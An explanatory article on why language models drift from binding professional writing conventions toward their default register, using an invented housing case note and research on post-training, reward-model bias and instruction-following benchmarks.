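# Getting language models to follow binding professional conventions instead of their default writing style

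## Binding conventions and the default register

Courts, hospitals and social-work agencies prescribe how their documents must look and read. A court may fix the form of every citation, and a housing agency may fix the headings of every case note. A *binding convention* is a rule about form or wording that the writer of a document may not waive. All the binding conventions that apply to a document make up its *specification*. Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT, can draft these documents in seconds. Social workers in England and Scotland already use AI tools to draft case notes, according to Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care*. A model's *default register* is the vocabulary, tone, structure and formatting it produces when it has no instructions about them, and it often conflicts with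 the specification.

### A housing note, written twice

The following case is invented. A caseworker visited a tenant, Ms. R., on March 9, 2026. Cardboard covered a broken kitchen window, unopened letters lay on the table, and the rent ledger showed $640 owing. Ms. R. said that her employer had cut her hours in January and that she had told the landlord about the window twice. The caseworker told her that she could read her record, and the two agreed on next steps. Given these facts and a bare request for a case note, an assistant model would typically write something like this:

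> **Home Visit Summary: March 9, 2026**
>
> **Overview**
>
> Ms. R. is currently facing financial strain and owes $640 in rent. She shares that her employer cut her hours in January and that she has reported a broken window to her landlord twice.
>
> **Observations**
>
> - **Home condition:** Cardboard covers a broken kitchen window.
> - **Emotional state:** Ms. R. seems overwhelmed, and a pile of unopened mail suggests that she is avoiding her finances.
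>
> **Next Steps**
>
> - The caseworker will call the landlord by March 13.
> - Ms. R. will bring her pay slips on March 16.
>
> Ms. R. knows that she can review her file at any time. With continued support, she is well positioned to regain stability.

The agency's template has six rules, and a note that follows them reads differently:

> **Contact**
>
> The caseworker visited Ms. R. at home on 2026-03-09. The rent ledger showed $640 owing.
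>
> **Observations**
>
> Cardboard covered a broken kitchen window. Unopened letters lay on the table.
>
> **Client statements**
>
> Ms. R. stated that her employer cut her hours in January. She stated that she had told the landlord about the window twice.
>
> **Actions**
>
> The caseworker agreed to call the landlord by 2026-03-13. Ms. R. agreed to bring her pay slips on 2026-03-16.
>
> The caseworker informed the client of the right to read this record.

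| Rule in the template | Kind of convention | Default version | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four fixed headings, in order | Structure | Broken: only "Observations" matches | A program |
| Past tense throughout | Register | Broken: "is currently facing" | A reader |
| Client statements attributed to the client | Required content | Kept: "She shares that" | A reader |
| No interpretation under "Observations" | Prohibited content | Broken: "seems overwhelmed", "is avoiding her finances" | A reader |
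| Closing sentence, word for word | Exact wording | Broken: a paraphrase | A program |
| Dates as year-month-day | Typography | Broken: "March 9, 2026" | A program |

The default version breaks five rules and keeps the attribution rule by luck, because the model's habit happens to agree with the agency there.

Real agencies have rules much like these. Switchboard's *Case Management Note Template* (2023), from a training service for refugee agencies, says that a complete note should always document the date and details of the service, the people involved and the next steps, and tells caseworkers to be objective. *Recording*, guidance from Camden Council in London, requires records about vulnerable tenants to be factual. Such documents can also contain advice that isn't binding, so anyone who turns one into instructions for a model has to separate the rules from the advice first. For example,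 Palm Beach County Continuum of Care's *Housing Focused Case Management Standards* (2022) lists what a client chart "must contain", including the objectives of each meeting and the reasons for any missed benchmark. It also lists topics that caseworkers may "consider" and includes appendixes labeled not mandatory.

### Which rules a program can check

*Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026), a study of the rules that programmers give to AI coding tools, defines a rule as verifiable only if a simple script could check it without false positives. The rules for headings, the closing sentence and the date format pass this test. The past-tense rule fails, although it looks mechanical, because a script that flags present-tense verbs would also flag a correct note that quotes Ms. R. saying "I owe two months". The attribution rule fails because the script would have to identify which facts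 came from the client.

Rules about required content often need two checks. For example, a script can confirm that the Palm Beach chart has an entry under missed benchmarks, but only a reader can tell whether the entry gives a reason.

Register is the hardest kind of convention to check, and researchers have mostly left it out of their automatic tests. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark with 25 types of instruction that a program can verify, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. It excludes instructions like "write with a funny tone" because the standard is unclear. *CAPITU* (Bonás, Malaquias Junior and colleagues, 2026), a similar benchmark for Brazilian Portuguese, leaves out "use formal register" because no list of informal words could be complete, so a model could use an unlisted one and still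 pass. A high score on either benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model can follow instructions about tone.

The invented template has no conditional rule, but real specifications often do. For example, under US regulations on addiction treatment records, a program that discloses a record with the patient's written consent must include one of two fixed statements (eCFR, *Consent requirements*). The shorter one is: "42 CFR part 2 prohibits unauthorized use or disclosure of these records." A script can easily find that sentence, but whether it belongs there depends on why the program is disclosing the record, and the record's text may not include the reason.

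### How a model writes

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For Claude, one token covers about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*, so the template's closing sentence comes to about twenty tokens. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software picks one, appends it, and the model computes again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

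P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Nothing in this loop marks the closing sentence as fixed. If each of its twenty correct tokens has a probability of 99 percent, and the software samples in proportion to the probabilities, the model reproduces the sentence exactly about 82 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per token, the figure is about 98 percent. The same applies to dates. After "visited Ms. R. at home on", the next token could be "March" or "2026", and the earlier text has to raise the probability of "2026" far enough.

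The probabilities come from training. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. This gives it broad knowledge, but *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) points out that it mainly teaches the model to continue text plausibly, which does not guarantee that it will do what a user asks. *Post-training* then turns the text predictor into an assistant, using example answers, human preferences or automatic rewards. In one common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank alternative answers and training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. Many of the model's writing habits also come from RLHF. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on examples from one domain, such as an agency's past notes.

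An agency that does no training can influence the model only through the text it reads. The six rules would go in the *system prompt*, a block of text before the user's request that usually holds standing instructions. The system prompt, the request, any attached files and the answer must all fit in the *context window*, the text the model can refer to as it writes. Anthropic's *Context windows* puts the limit at one million tokens for many of its recent models, enough for thousands of case notes. But Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall fall as the window fills, so the model can fail to follow a rule even when everything fits.

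### Two scores

Two common scores measure how well a batch of drafts follows a specification. The *per-rule score* is the share of rules that the drafts satisfy. The *strict score* is the share of drafts that satisfy every rule. The default note above keeps one rule of six, so its per-rule score is 17 percent. A second draft that fixed everything except the date format would reach 83 percent, but the strict score would be zero for both.

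On IFEval, Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, followed 83.6 percent of individual rules and followed every rule in 76.9 percent of prompts. For PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, the figures were 55.8 and 43.1 percent. Each prompt contained only one to three rules, and the gap between the two scores widens with more rules per prompt.

The word "strict" can cause confusion here because in the IFEval paper it describes the checker. The paper's "loose" checker also accepts an answer if it passes once the program has deleted bold and italic markers, the first line (often a courtesy such as "Sure, here it is:") or the last line. With that allowance, GPT-4's share of fully compliant answers rose from 76.9 to 79.3 percent. A records office may make no such allowance, because a mandatory sentence with asterisks around it is a different string of characters.

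Professions usually care about the strict score because they file whole documents, and one defect can spoil a document. The eCFR text of the addiction-records regulation requires a consent form to contain several elements, including the patient's name, the purpose and an expiration date or event. It forbids any disclosure based on a form that on its face substantially fails any one of these requirements. Camden Council tells its staff that all case records are legal documents and serve as evidence in audits, inspections and legal proceedings. A supervisor also cannot tell from a per-rule score of 95 percent which notes contain the errors, so somebody still has to read them all.

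The strict score counts a misplaced hyphen in a date the same as an unfounded remark about a client's state of mind, so the per-rule score, broken down by rule, is better for finding out what to fix.

### When a model does the checking

Half the rules in the template need a reader to check them, and for thousands of notes that reader is often another language model. This *judge* model receives a document and one rule, and answers yes or no to whether the document follows the rule. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 judges on 2,458 such decisions with human labels. The score is the average of the share of satisfied rules that the judge recognizes and the share of broken rules that it catches. On research reports of about 7,100 tokens, the best judge scored 94.7 percent, about the same as people at 94.5. On logs of coding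 sessions of about 49,400 tokens, the best judge scored 89.4 and people 90.5. Most judges did better on rules about format than on rules about logic or facts.

Judges tend to be too lenient. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) scored judges separately on recognizing when rules were followed and when they were broken, using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both misses and false alarms. The best judge, Gemini-3-Pro, scored 0.91 on followed rules but only 0.68 on broken ones, while people scored 0.92 and 0.74. The gap between judges and people was widest for rules about style and social situation, which scripts cannot check. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a more recent judge, GPT 5.6-Terra, agreed with people on 90.5 percent of 4,390 decisions about computer-use tasks. The different tasks mean the numbers are not directly comparable, but this result is no reason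 to think that judges have stopped making errors.

Under a strict score, where a note must pass every rule, wrongly failing a rule matters more than wrongly passing one. If a judge wrongly fails 5 percent of the rules that a note has kept, and its errors are independent, a flawless six-rule note passes with probability 0.95⁶, or about 74 percent. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) found that this kind of multiplication predicted the pass rates of correct reports to within two percentage points. Correct reports passed six handwritten checks at least 95.8 percent of the time, whichever judge applied them, but passed a machine-generated checklist at most 4.2 percent of the time. With no checklist, one judge approved every report that had missed a finding. On this evidence, an agency should work on the wording of the checks before it pays for a stronger judge.

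### Three causes of failure

When a draft breaks a rule, the model may not have known the rule, may have known it but reverted to its default style, or may have been unable to follow it exactly. Each cause needs a different remedy, and a score alone is not enough to identify the cause.

Ignorance of the rule is the easiest cause of failure to demonstrate, because a researcher can withhold the rule. *DIAL* (2026) did this with five openly downloadable models on IFEval. Without the instructions, the models still satisfied them on about 10 percent of prompts, by chance or habit. The strict score rose to between 62 and 83 percent when the prompt included the instructions. Telling the models the rules removed most of the failures, and the rest had some other cause.

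A test can detect habit only if its rule conflicts with what the model would do anyway. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* gives small models a familiar task with an altered instruction, then grades the answers against the usual solution. A match suggests that the model ignored the change. In *ICLWorld*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used three conflicting versions of each rule, such as three different letter cases for the same notification, so a fixed habit could satisfy at most one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 49, 49 and 76 percent of computer tasks under the individual versions, but only 38 percent of tasks succeeded under all three.

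Liu and colleagues also quizzed the models on the rule before the tasks began. GPT-6 Astra picked the right answer 97.3 percent of the time but completed only 57.7 percent of the same tasks. Ignorance of the rule is therefore very unlikely to explain the failures, but it is unclear how many came from habit, because the tasks involved clicking through unfamiliar applications and a run could fail for reasons unrelated to the rule. *MultiVerse* (2026) better separates broken instructions from other failures. In 30.6 percent of failed attempts, the model did the task correctly but violated an instruction. Rules on content and format were among those most often broken. The test's designers had added instructions to make a model fail, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary use.

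Inexact execution is clearest in counting. A model that writes one token at a time has no built-in counter, and tokens do not correspond exactly to words or letters. Bonás and colleagues list exact counts among the persistent difficulties for the 18 models they tested, although the best, GPT-5.2 with step-by-step reasoning, scored 98.5 percent overall.

The housing note could fail in any of these ways. A model that writes "March 9, 2026" without having seen the template did not know the rule. If the template is in the system prompt and the model formats the date correctly under "Contact" but writes "March 13" under "Actions", the cause is probably habit. If the agency had asked for exactly 120 words, a 123-word note would suggest an execution error. An error in the closing sentence is harder to diagnose. The model may have written "the right to review this record" because that is its usual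 phrasing or because it miscopied the required sentence, and one draft is not enough to tell which.

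## How training produces the default register

One draft that says Ms. R. "is currently facing financial strain" could be an accident. To show that a model has a habit, researchers have to compare a lot of its writing with what people write in the same situation. Several groups have applied register analysis, an existing linguistic method for comparing kinds of writing, to language models. Other researchers have looked for the source of the habits in post-training.

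### Measuring register

The linguist Douglas Biber published the standard version for English in 1988. A program counts 67 grammatical features in each text, such as past-tense verbs, third-person pronouns and nominalizations (nouns built from other words, like "stability" from "stable"). Many of these counts rise and fall together. Stories, for example, have many past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, while contracts have few of either. Biber used factor analysis, a statistical technique that finds groups of measurements that vary together, to reduce the 67 counts to six dimensions. One dimension runs from narrative to non-narrative text, and another from "involved" language, such as conversation, to informational language, such as encyclopedia entries. A text's score on a dimension is a weighted sum of its feature counts.

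The housing agency's past-tense rule moves a note toward the narrative end, while the default version's present tense moves it away. These scores describe tendencies across many texts, so they can show a model's habits but not whether one note follows the rule.

### Models before and after post-training

A *base model* has had only pretraining, while an *instruction-tuned* model has also had post-training. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, compared 16 models, some of each kind, with human writers. They gave each model the first 500 words of British English texts from many genres and had it continue each text. They then scored the model's continuation and the human author's on Biber's six dimensions.

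Human authors also change style within a text, so the benchmark divides a model's average shift on each dimension by the standard error of the difference between the two halves of the human texts. The overall score is √(b₁² + … + b₆²), where b₁ to b₆ are the results for the six dimensions. A score of zero would mean no average shift on any dimension.

In English, most models wrote in a more informational and less abstract style than the human authors. They also shifted, often strongly, toward explicit reference, naming things in full where people used words like "here" and "then". They shifted little on the narrative dimension. The base version of Llama 3.1, Meta's open 405-billion-parameter model, came closest to the human authors overall. Its shift was about as large as the difference between the two halves of a human text. The older OpenAI base model davinci-002 also did well, especially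 on explicit reference, where most other models failed. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 failed completely on some texts, and its continuations of those texts all had nearly the same scores.

Czech, which makes up far less of the training data, was much harder for the models. The Czech version of the method reduces 137 features to eight dimensions. The best model in Czech, Claude 3 Opus, had an overall score of almost 40, only slightly better than the worst models in English. No base model produced usable Czech, so the comparison between base and instruction-tuned models covers only English.

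That comparison also favors base models, because continuing a text is what pretraining teaches. The instruction-tuned models tended to treat the 500 words as a problem to solve, so Milička and colleagues had to add an instruction to keep the same style. When they replaced that instruction with the long system prompt from OpenAI's ChatGPT product, GPT-3.5 Turbo's style ended up closer to GPT-4's than to its own under the short prompt. Some of what users see as a model's default register may therefore come from the product's hidden instructions.

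### Seven models in five registers

An agency would usually describe the document it wants instead of supplying its first half. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) tested models this way in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*. Seven instruction-tuned open models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, each wrote 600 texts in each of five registers: casual conversation, introductions to research papers, wikiHow instructions, short stories and BBC news. The prompts gave details such as the topic and the speakers, but no text to continue.

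To compare 600 human texts with 600 model texts, the study uses *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), a measure of how far apart two collections are. Each text becomes a list of 67 numbers, one for each of Biber's features. A similarity function, k, equals 1 for two texts with identical numbers and falls toward 0 as the numbers move apart. The squared MMD combines three averages:

MMD² = average k(human, human) + average k(model, model) − 2 × average k(human, model)

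If a model writes as people do, a human text is on average as similar to a model text as to another human text, and the terms cancel to zero. Suppose instead, with invented figures, that the average similarity is 0.40 between human texts, 0.50 between model texts and 0.38 between a human text and a model text. The score is then 0.40 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.38 = 0.14. The measure also detects a lack of variety, so a model that wrote 600 perfectly average texts would still get a positive score because human texts vary more.

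Two random samples of human texts also differ slightly, with an upper limit of about 0.0025. Every model's difference from human texts exceeded that limit in every register. Conversation was much harder for the models than wikiHow instructions. Alibaba's Qwen 3 models came closest to human texts in conversation, stories and news, while Apertus 70B came closest in research papers and wikiHow instructions. Larger models did not do consistently better.

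Almost everywhere, the models used longer words, more nominalizations and more clauses built on a present participle ("citing reduced hours") than the human texts did. In most cases they also used fewer past-tense verbs, so the housing template's past-tense rule works against a common tendency. A simple classifier given only the 67 counts could separate human from model texts with 92.0 to 98.8 percent accuracy within any one register.

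In four of the five registers, the models also varied less from text to text than people did. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (Dentella, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that college essays and Wikipedia entries by the older ChatGPT-3.5 differed from each other less than people's did, although a reworded prompt made the model's two kinds of text differ more.

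Nieth and colleagues' results suggest that post-training contributes to the default register. Apertus, which was instruction-tuned on about 4 million examples, was closer to human writing in four of the five registers than Llama 3.3, which was tuned on over 10 million. This is weak evidence, because the two models also differ in pretraining data and training method. The study also left out base models, which tend not to follow instructions, so it can't isolate the effect of post-training. Neither this study nor the benchmark measured case notes or court filings.

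### How a preference becomes a habit

Stronger evidence about post-training comes from studies of its parts. Post-training usually starts with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) on example answers, followed by preference training. RLHF first uses people's choices between pairs of answers to train a *reward model*, a second model that scores answers numerically. It then trains the language model to write answers that score well. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) has the same goal but trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model.

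If people tend to choose answers with lists, a reward model can learn to reward the lists themselves. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* with five features: length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). For each feature, they had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate it, then rewrite them again to remove it, so both versions were machine edits. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

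Four reward models and three commercial models acting as judges preferred the more structured version 89.5 percent of the time and the longer version 60.1 percent of the time. Across the five features, they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 percent of cases.

All four reward models were trained on the same public dataset, so Bharadwaj and colleagues looked there for the source of their preferences. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one of the two answers had list formatting, people chose that answer 65.5 percent of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4 percent. The reward models relied on such features far more than people did. On the rewritten pairs, the average correlation between a feature and the preferred answer was +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people.

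To correct this, the researchers added training pairs in which the losing answer contained an exaggerated version of the feature. The reward models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and they scored about the same as before on a general test of quality. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose slightly for structure, from 12.6 to 17.3 percent, and for sycophancy, from 40.6 to 44.4 percent.

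The result for structure matters most for professional documents. The reward models' preference for lists was close to that of the human raters, so there was little error to correct. But the raters were judging a chatbot's answers to general questions. A housing supervisor reading a case note might well prefer a different structure, and correcting the models toward average human taste would not help that supervisor.

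### From a small reward to a large change

Preference training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. The usual objective is to raise the reward while staying close to a *reference model*, which is normally the model as it stood before this stage. A setting called β (beta) controls how heavily training penalizes moving away. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the best possible result:

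π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer and r is the reward. The tuned model's probability of giving an answer, π, is proportional to the reference model's probability, π_ref, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

Suppose the reference model uses a list in 20 percent of its answers to some prompt, list answers get 0.2 more reward than the others, and β is 0.1. The weight of the list answers is multiplied by exp(0.2 / 0.1) = exp(2), or about 7.39, and becomes 0.20 × 7.39 = 1.48, while the other answers keep a weight of 0.80. List answers now make up 1.48 / (1.48 + 0.80), or about 65 percent, of all answers.

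A reward difference of 0.2 is small. Under the usual model of preferences, the chance that one answer beats another is 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d is the difference in reward, so the list answer would win only 55 percent of the time. The 65.5 percent preference in the training data would correspond to a difference of about 0.64, and with the same β, lists would then appear in more than 99 percent of answers. With the original difference of 0.2 and a β of 0.5, they would appear in only 27 percent.

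Real training stops short of this ideal result, and the example assumes that the answers are otherwise equally good, but it still shows which way training shifts the model. Because the formula multiplies existing probabilities, preference training mostly amplifies what the model already did some of the time.

### Habits that spread

The reward in the formula depends on the prompt, so a model could in principle learn to use lists in chat answers and leave them out of case notes. In practice, habits can spread beyond the situation that produced them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in its metaphors, and traces this to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward for that personality tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers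 to the same problem without them.

The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins. But as training went on, the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples with and without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI also found many creature words in the example answers it used to fine-tune a later model, GPT-5.5. Some fine-tuning examples are a model's own earlier output, so training on them can reinforce its habits. This is better evidence than most outside studies can offer, because OpenAI could inspect both the rewards and the training data.

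Outside researchers have found a similar pattern for a more common habit, the phrase "not X, but Y". In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) studied the phrase in Mandarin and found that five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as people did. They judged 52.8 percent of the models' uses correct but unnecessary, compared with 33.3 percent of the human uses. Three of five reward models usually scored these unnecessary uses higher than the same content reordered as "Y, not X".

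They also followed five families of open models through training. The phrase became more common after SFT in all five, and more common again after DPO in the two families with a DPO version. In two public preference datasets, the winning answers were 14.7 and 26.5 percent more likely than the losing ones to contain it. These results fit the reward account, but ten of the twelve open models they tested still used the phrase less than people did. Something else about the commercial models, perhaps their private training data, must explain their much higher rates.

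### Which stage is responsible

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which comes before preference training, also leaves habits in a model. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked habits that SFT data had introduced into Tülu 3, a family of open models. Later training stages strengthened some and weakened others with no clear pattern, but generally did not remove them.

Which training stage has the larger effect can depend on model size. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how much each stage narrowed the range of likely continuations when OLMo 2, another open model, wrote stories. In the 7-billion-parameter version, SFT cut the range by 42.3 percent and DPO by 20.5 percent. In the 13-billion-parameter version, SFT cut it by 14.9 percent and DPO by 25.6 percent.

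Correcting one habit can create another. Lamparth and colleagues penalized length while training a small Llama model. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. The researchers then reviewed 30 published methods for correcting such biases and found that none reported enough evidence that it had removed a bias instead of shifting it elsewhere.

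Reward models can also overcorrect for wordiness. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on math answers of different lengths. An older model favored wordy answers, while several newer ones penalized them, sometimes so heavily that a short wrong answer scored higher than a long correct one. The common complaint that preference training makes models wordy may therefore no longer apply to some newer reward models.

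### Markdown and the em dash

Formatting is the most visible part of the default register. Chat models often write in *markdown*, a plain-text notation in which number signs mark headings and asterisks mark bold text. Freeburg (2026) proposed in *The Last Fingerprint* that markdown in the training data also explains why many models use so many em dashes. On this account, models learn from markdown that dashes mark boundaries between units of text, and they keep using em dashes when told to avoid headings and lists because the em dash is also ordinary punctuation.

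Freeburg had twelve models from five companies write essays of about 1,000 words, with and without an instruction to use plain prose and no markdown. The instruction removed headings, bullets, bold text and numbered lists completely from eleven models and almost completely from the other, Claude Haiku 3.5. Em dashes often remained. Four models then wrote under a further instruction that banned em dashes by name:

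| Em dashes per 1,000 words | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
| Markdown forbidden | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Markdown and em dashes forbidden | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Eight published human essays averaged 3.23 em dashes per 1,000 words, ranging from 0.33 to 17.12. GPT-4.1 used more than that average even when directly told not to use them. Finding out whether instructions can override stronger habits requires tests in which the two directly conflict.

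The measurements are useful, but they don't establish the cause. Freeburg inferred the role of markdown from the models' output and did not count dashes in any training data. There is also a simpler explanation for why em dashes persisted under a ban on markdown: the instruction listed headings, bullets, bold text and lists but never mentioned dashes. We would therefore expect some dashes to remain under any theory of where they came from.

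The most direct test compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Em dashes fell from 0.49 per 1,000 words in the base model to none in the tuned one, and markdown features fell from 28 to 5. If pretraining on markdown created the em dash habit and post-training amplified it, em dashes should have become more common. The base model's rate was well below the human average and came from only four dashes in 8,186 words, so it is poor evidence that pretraining had made the model unusually prone to using them.

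Freeburg replies that post-training can amplify the tendency in one company's models and suppress it in another's. That may be true, but it makes the theory compatible with either result, as Freeburg acknowledges. The dashes could instead come from nineteenth-century books in the training data, or from raters who think dashes look educated. A better test would train otherwise identical models with and without markdown in their data. Until someone does this, the original source of the habit is unknown, and the evidence supports only the narrower claim that post-training strongly affects how often a model uses em dashes.

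### How much models differ

The shared tendencies do not amount to a single "AI style". *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on 25 measures, using open-ended questions with no instructions about style. For each measure, the score is 1 when answers from two different models are as alike as two answers from the same model, and 0 when they are as different as randomly paired answers.

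The models' answers were similar in overall meaning, with a score of 0.905, and somewhat less so in whether they used a list, at 0.700. They were much less similar in their headings (0.242), opening phrases (0.115) and closing phrases (0.101). So a courtesy at the top of a document or an offer of help at the end is a habit of a particular model. Most of the 18 models were small or inexpensive, and larger ones may behave differently.

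The gap between model and human writing also varies. In the English benchmark, most models closely matched human writing on the narrative dimension. GPT-3.5 Turbo's chat and text-completion versions wrote fiction quite differently from each other but barely differed on press and academic texts. A poor result in one register is therefore only weak evidence that a model will do poorly in another.

Model habits also change between releases. Qiu and colleagues followed five families of open models from 2024 to 2026 and found that each model's answers had become more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. Differences between models grew on 14 of 21 measures. Models became more similar in whether they used lists, but the difference between their closing phrases more than doubled. An agency that switches models, or whose supplier updates one, can expect the new drafts to break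 different rules.

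## Instructions that contradict the model's habits

The housing agency's date rule is a single clear instruction, but it contradicts the model's habit of writing "March 9, 2026". IFEval, the best-known test of instruction following, has 541 prompts but provides little evidence of how often models follow an instruction that contradicts a habit. Dong, Hu and colleagues point out in *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) that IFEval's instructions generally don't conflict with a model's training. For example, a request for 300 words changes the answer, but nothing in post-training discourages answers of that length.

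The DIAL experiments showed that most of IFEval's prompts require something the model would not have done anyway. But a rule can require something the model wouldn't otherwise do without opposing one of its habits. A model could therefore do very well on IFEval and still write lists when a court forbids them.

### Turning habits into test questions

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse IFEval*, built a benchmark around such conflicts. An earlier version appeared in September 2025. Several of the researchers work at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind the Doubao models. They began with the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning, which annotators write to an ideal of correctness, readability and good structure. The researchers listed the norms behind these answers and inverted them to get eight types of instruction:

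| Type | Usual norm | Example of the inverted instruction | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question correction | Questions have a right answer | A multiple-choice problem with four wrong options | 90 |
| Intentional textual flaws | Clean spelling | Three sentences with one, two and three typos | 86 |
| Code without comments | Well-documented code | A database command with no comments | 198 |
| Counter-conventional formatting | Lists and short paragraphs | Ten pieces of fitness advice with no list or paragraph breaks | 82 |
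| Deliberately incorrect answers | Correct answers | Ten easy questions, with only five to get right | 186 |
| Instructional induction | Standard solutions to classic problems | Two runners finish a 400-meter path at different speeds; how far did each run? | 154 |
| Mid-turn instruction modification | One stable request | A message that withdraws most of its own questions | 108 |
| Counterfactual answering | True facts | A question to answer only from a passage with a false claim in it | 108 |

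Experts wrote the first questions, language models generated more, and people screened the results. The final set has 1,012 questions in 23 subject areas, half in English and half in Chinese.

Language models also judge the answers. To validate these judges, the researchers compared their verdicts with human scores on two answers to each question. The first judge was right 88 percent of the time. The researchers then picked the most accurate judge for each type of instruction and improved the judges' prompts, which raised accuracy to 98 percent. Because they chose the judges for their accuracy on this kind of check, the final figure may be slightly too high.

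### The scores and a labeling problem

Zhang and colleagues tested 22 models. OpenAI's o3, set to its high level of reasoning, came first in both languages, with 75.7 percent in English and 76.5 in Chinese. These are some of the English scores, with the column labels that the paper gives them:

| Model | Overall | "Counter-conventional formatting" | "Code without comments" |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high) | 75.7 | 68.4 | 82.9 |
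| GPT-5 (high) | 73.7 | 72.7 | 83.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.6 | 56.6 | 75.6 |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 67.2 | 47.5 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 54.2 | 57.9 | 79.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50.0 | 29.3 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-235B (non-thinking) | 40.3 | 21.7 | 85.4 |

The labels on the last two columns are probably swapped. The overall score is an average over 506 questions, so each type counts in proportion to its number of questions. For o3, the average matches the published 75.66 only if the column labeled formatting covers 99 questions and the one labeled code covers 41. With those weights swapped, it would be 77.3. GPT-5's overall score also fits only the first weights. But the paper lists 99 English questions on code and 41 on formatting. That count is probably right, because reference answers in the larger group are almost eight times as long, as one would expect if they contain code.

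The difference matters a great deal for professional documents. As labeled, the scores suggest that several strong models broke an unusual formatting instruction about half the time. If the labels are swapped, each of the 22 models followed such instructions 62 to 86 percent of the time. Until someone corrects the table or reruns the test, the formatting score is poor evidence either way. The overall scores are not affected.

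### Thinking before answering

A *thinking* model writes out intermediate reasoning before its final answer. The thinking version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B beat the non-thinking version by 14 points in English and 27 in Chinese. The two versions were trained differently, which could explain part of the gap. A better comparison comes from a single ByteDance model, which also scored higher with thinking switched on than off.

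Zhang and colleagues suggest that thinking lets a model plan the answer, draft it and check the draft against the instruction. This is plausible, but they took the explanation from earlier research and did not test it separately. The labeling problem also makes it unclear whether thinking helps with formatting. As labeled, thinking raised Qwen3-235B's English formatting score from 21.7 to 57.9 percent, but with the labels exchanged, thinking lowered it from 85.4 to 79.7 percent.

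Non-thinking models also dropped the most in rank compared with IFEval. The non-thinking Qwen3-235B ranked fifth on IFEval and fell at least eight places on the inverse test. However, o3 led both rankings, so the two tests measure some of the same ability.

In a further experiment, the researchers sampled 32 answers to each question and kept the best. Four of five models then scored around 90 percent or higher. The researchers conclude that the models can follow the instructions, which seems right, but the result is weak evidence that they do so reliably. If its attempts were independent, a model that followed an instruction only 7 percent of the time would succeed at least once in 32 tries about 90 percent of the time. Resampling could still help an agency with rules that a program can check, because the program can discard the failures.

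### What an impractical test can show

Zhang and colleagues don't consider the instructions meaningful in practice. They compare the benchmark to an IQ test, whose puzzles rarely come up in daily life but can still measure intelligence. On this view, odd instructions measure how well a model follows any instruction its training did not cover.

The paper doesn't support the analogy well enough. Psychologists can check IQ scores against results in school and at work, but the paper has no comparable evidence that models with high scores also follow real conventions better.

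The test also may not measure a single ability. Claude 4 Opus scored 90.3 percent on deliberately incorrect answers in English but 29.6 percent on question correction. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B showed the opposite pattern, scoring 32.6 and 65.9 percent. If scores on such similar-sounding skills can differ this much, neither is a good guide to whether a model will write dates in an agency's format.

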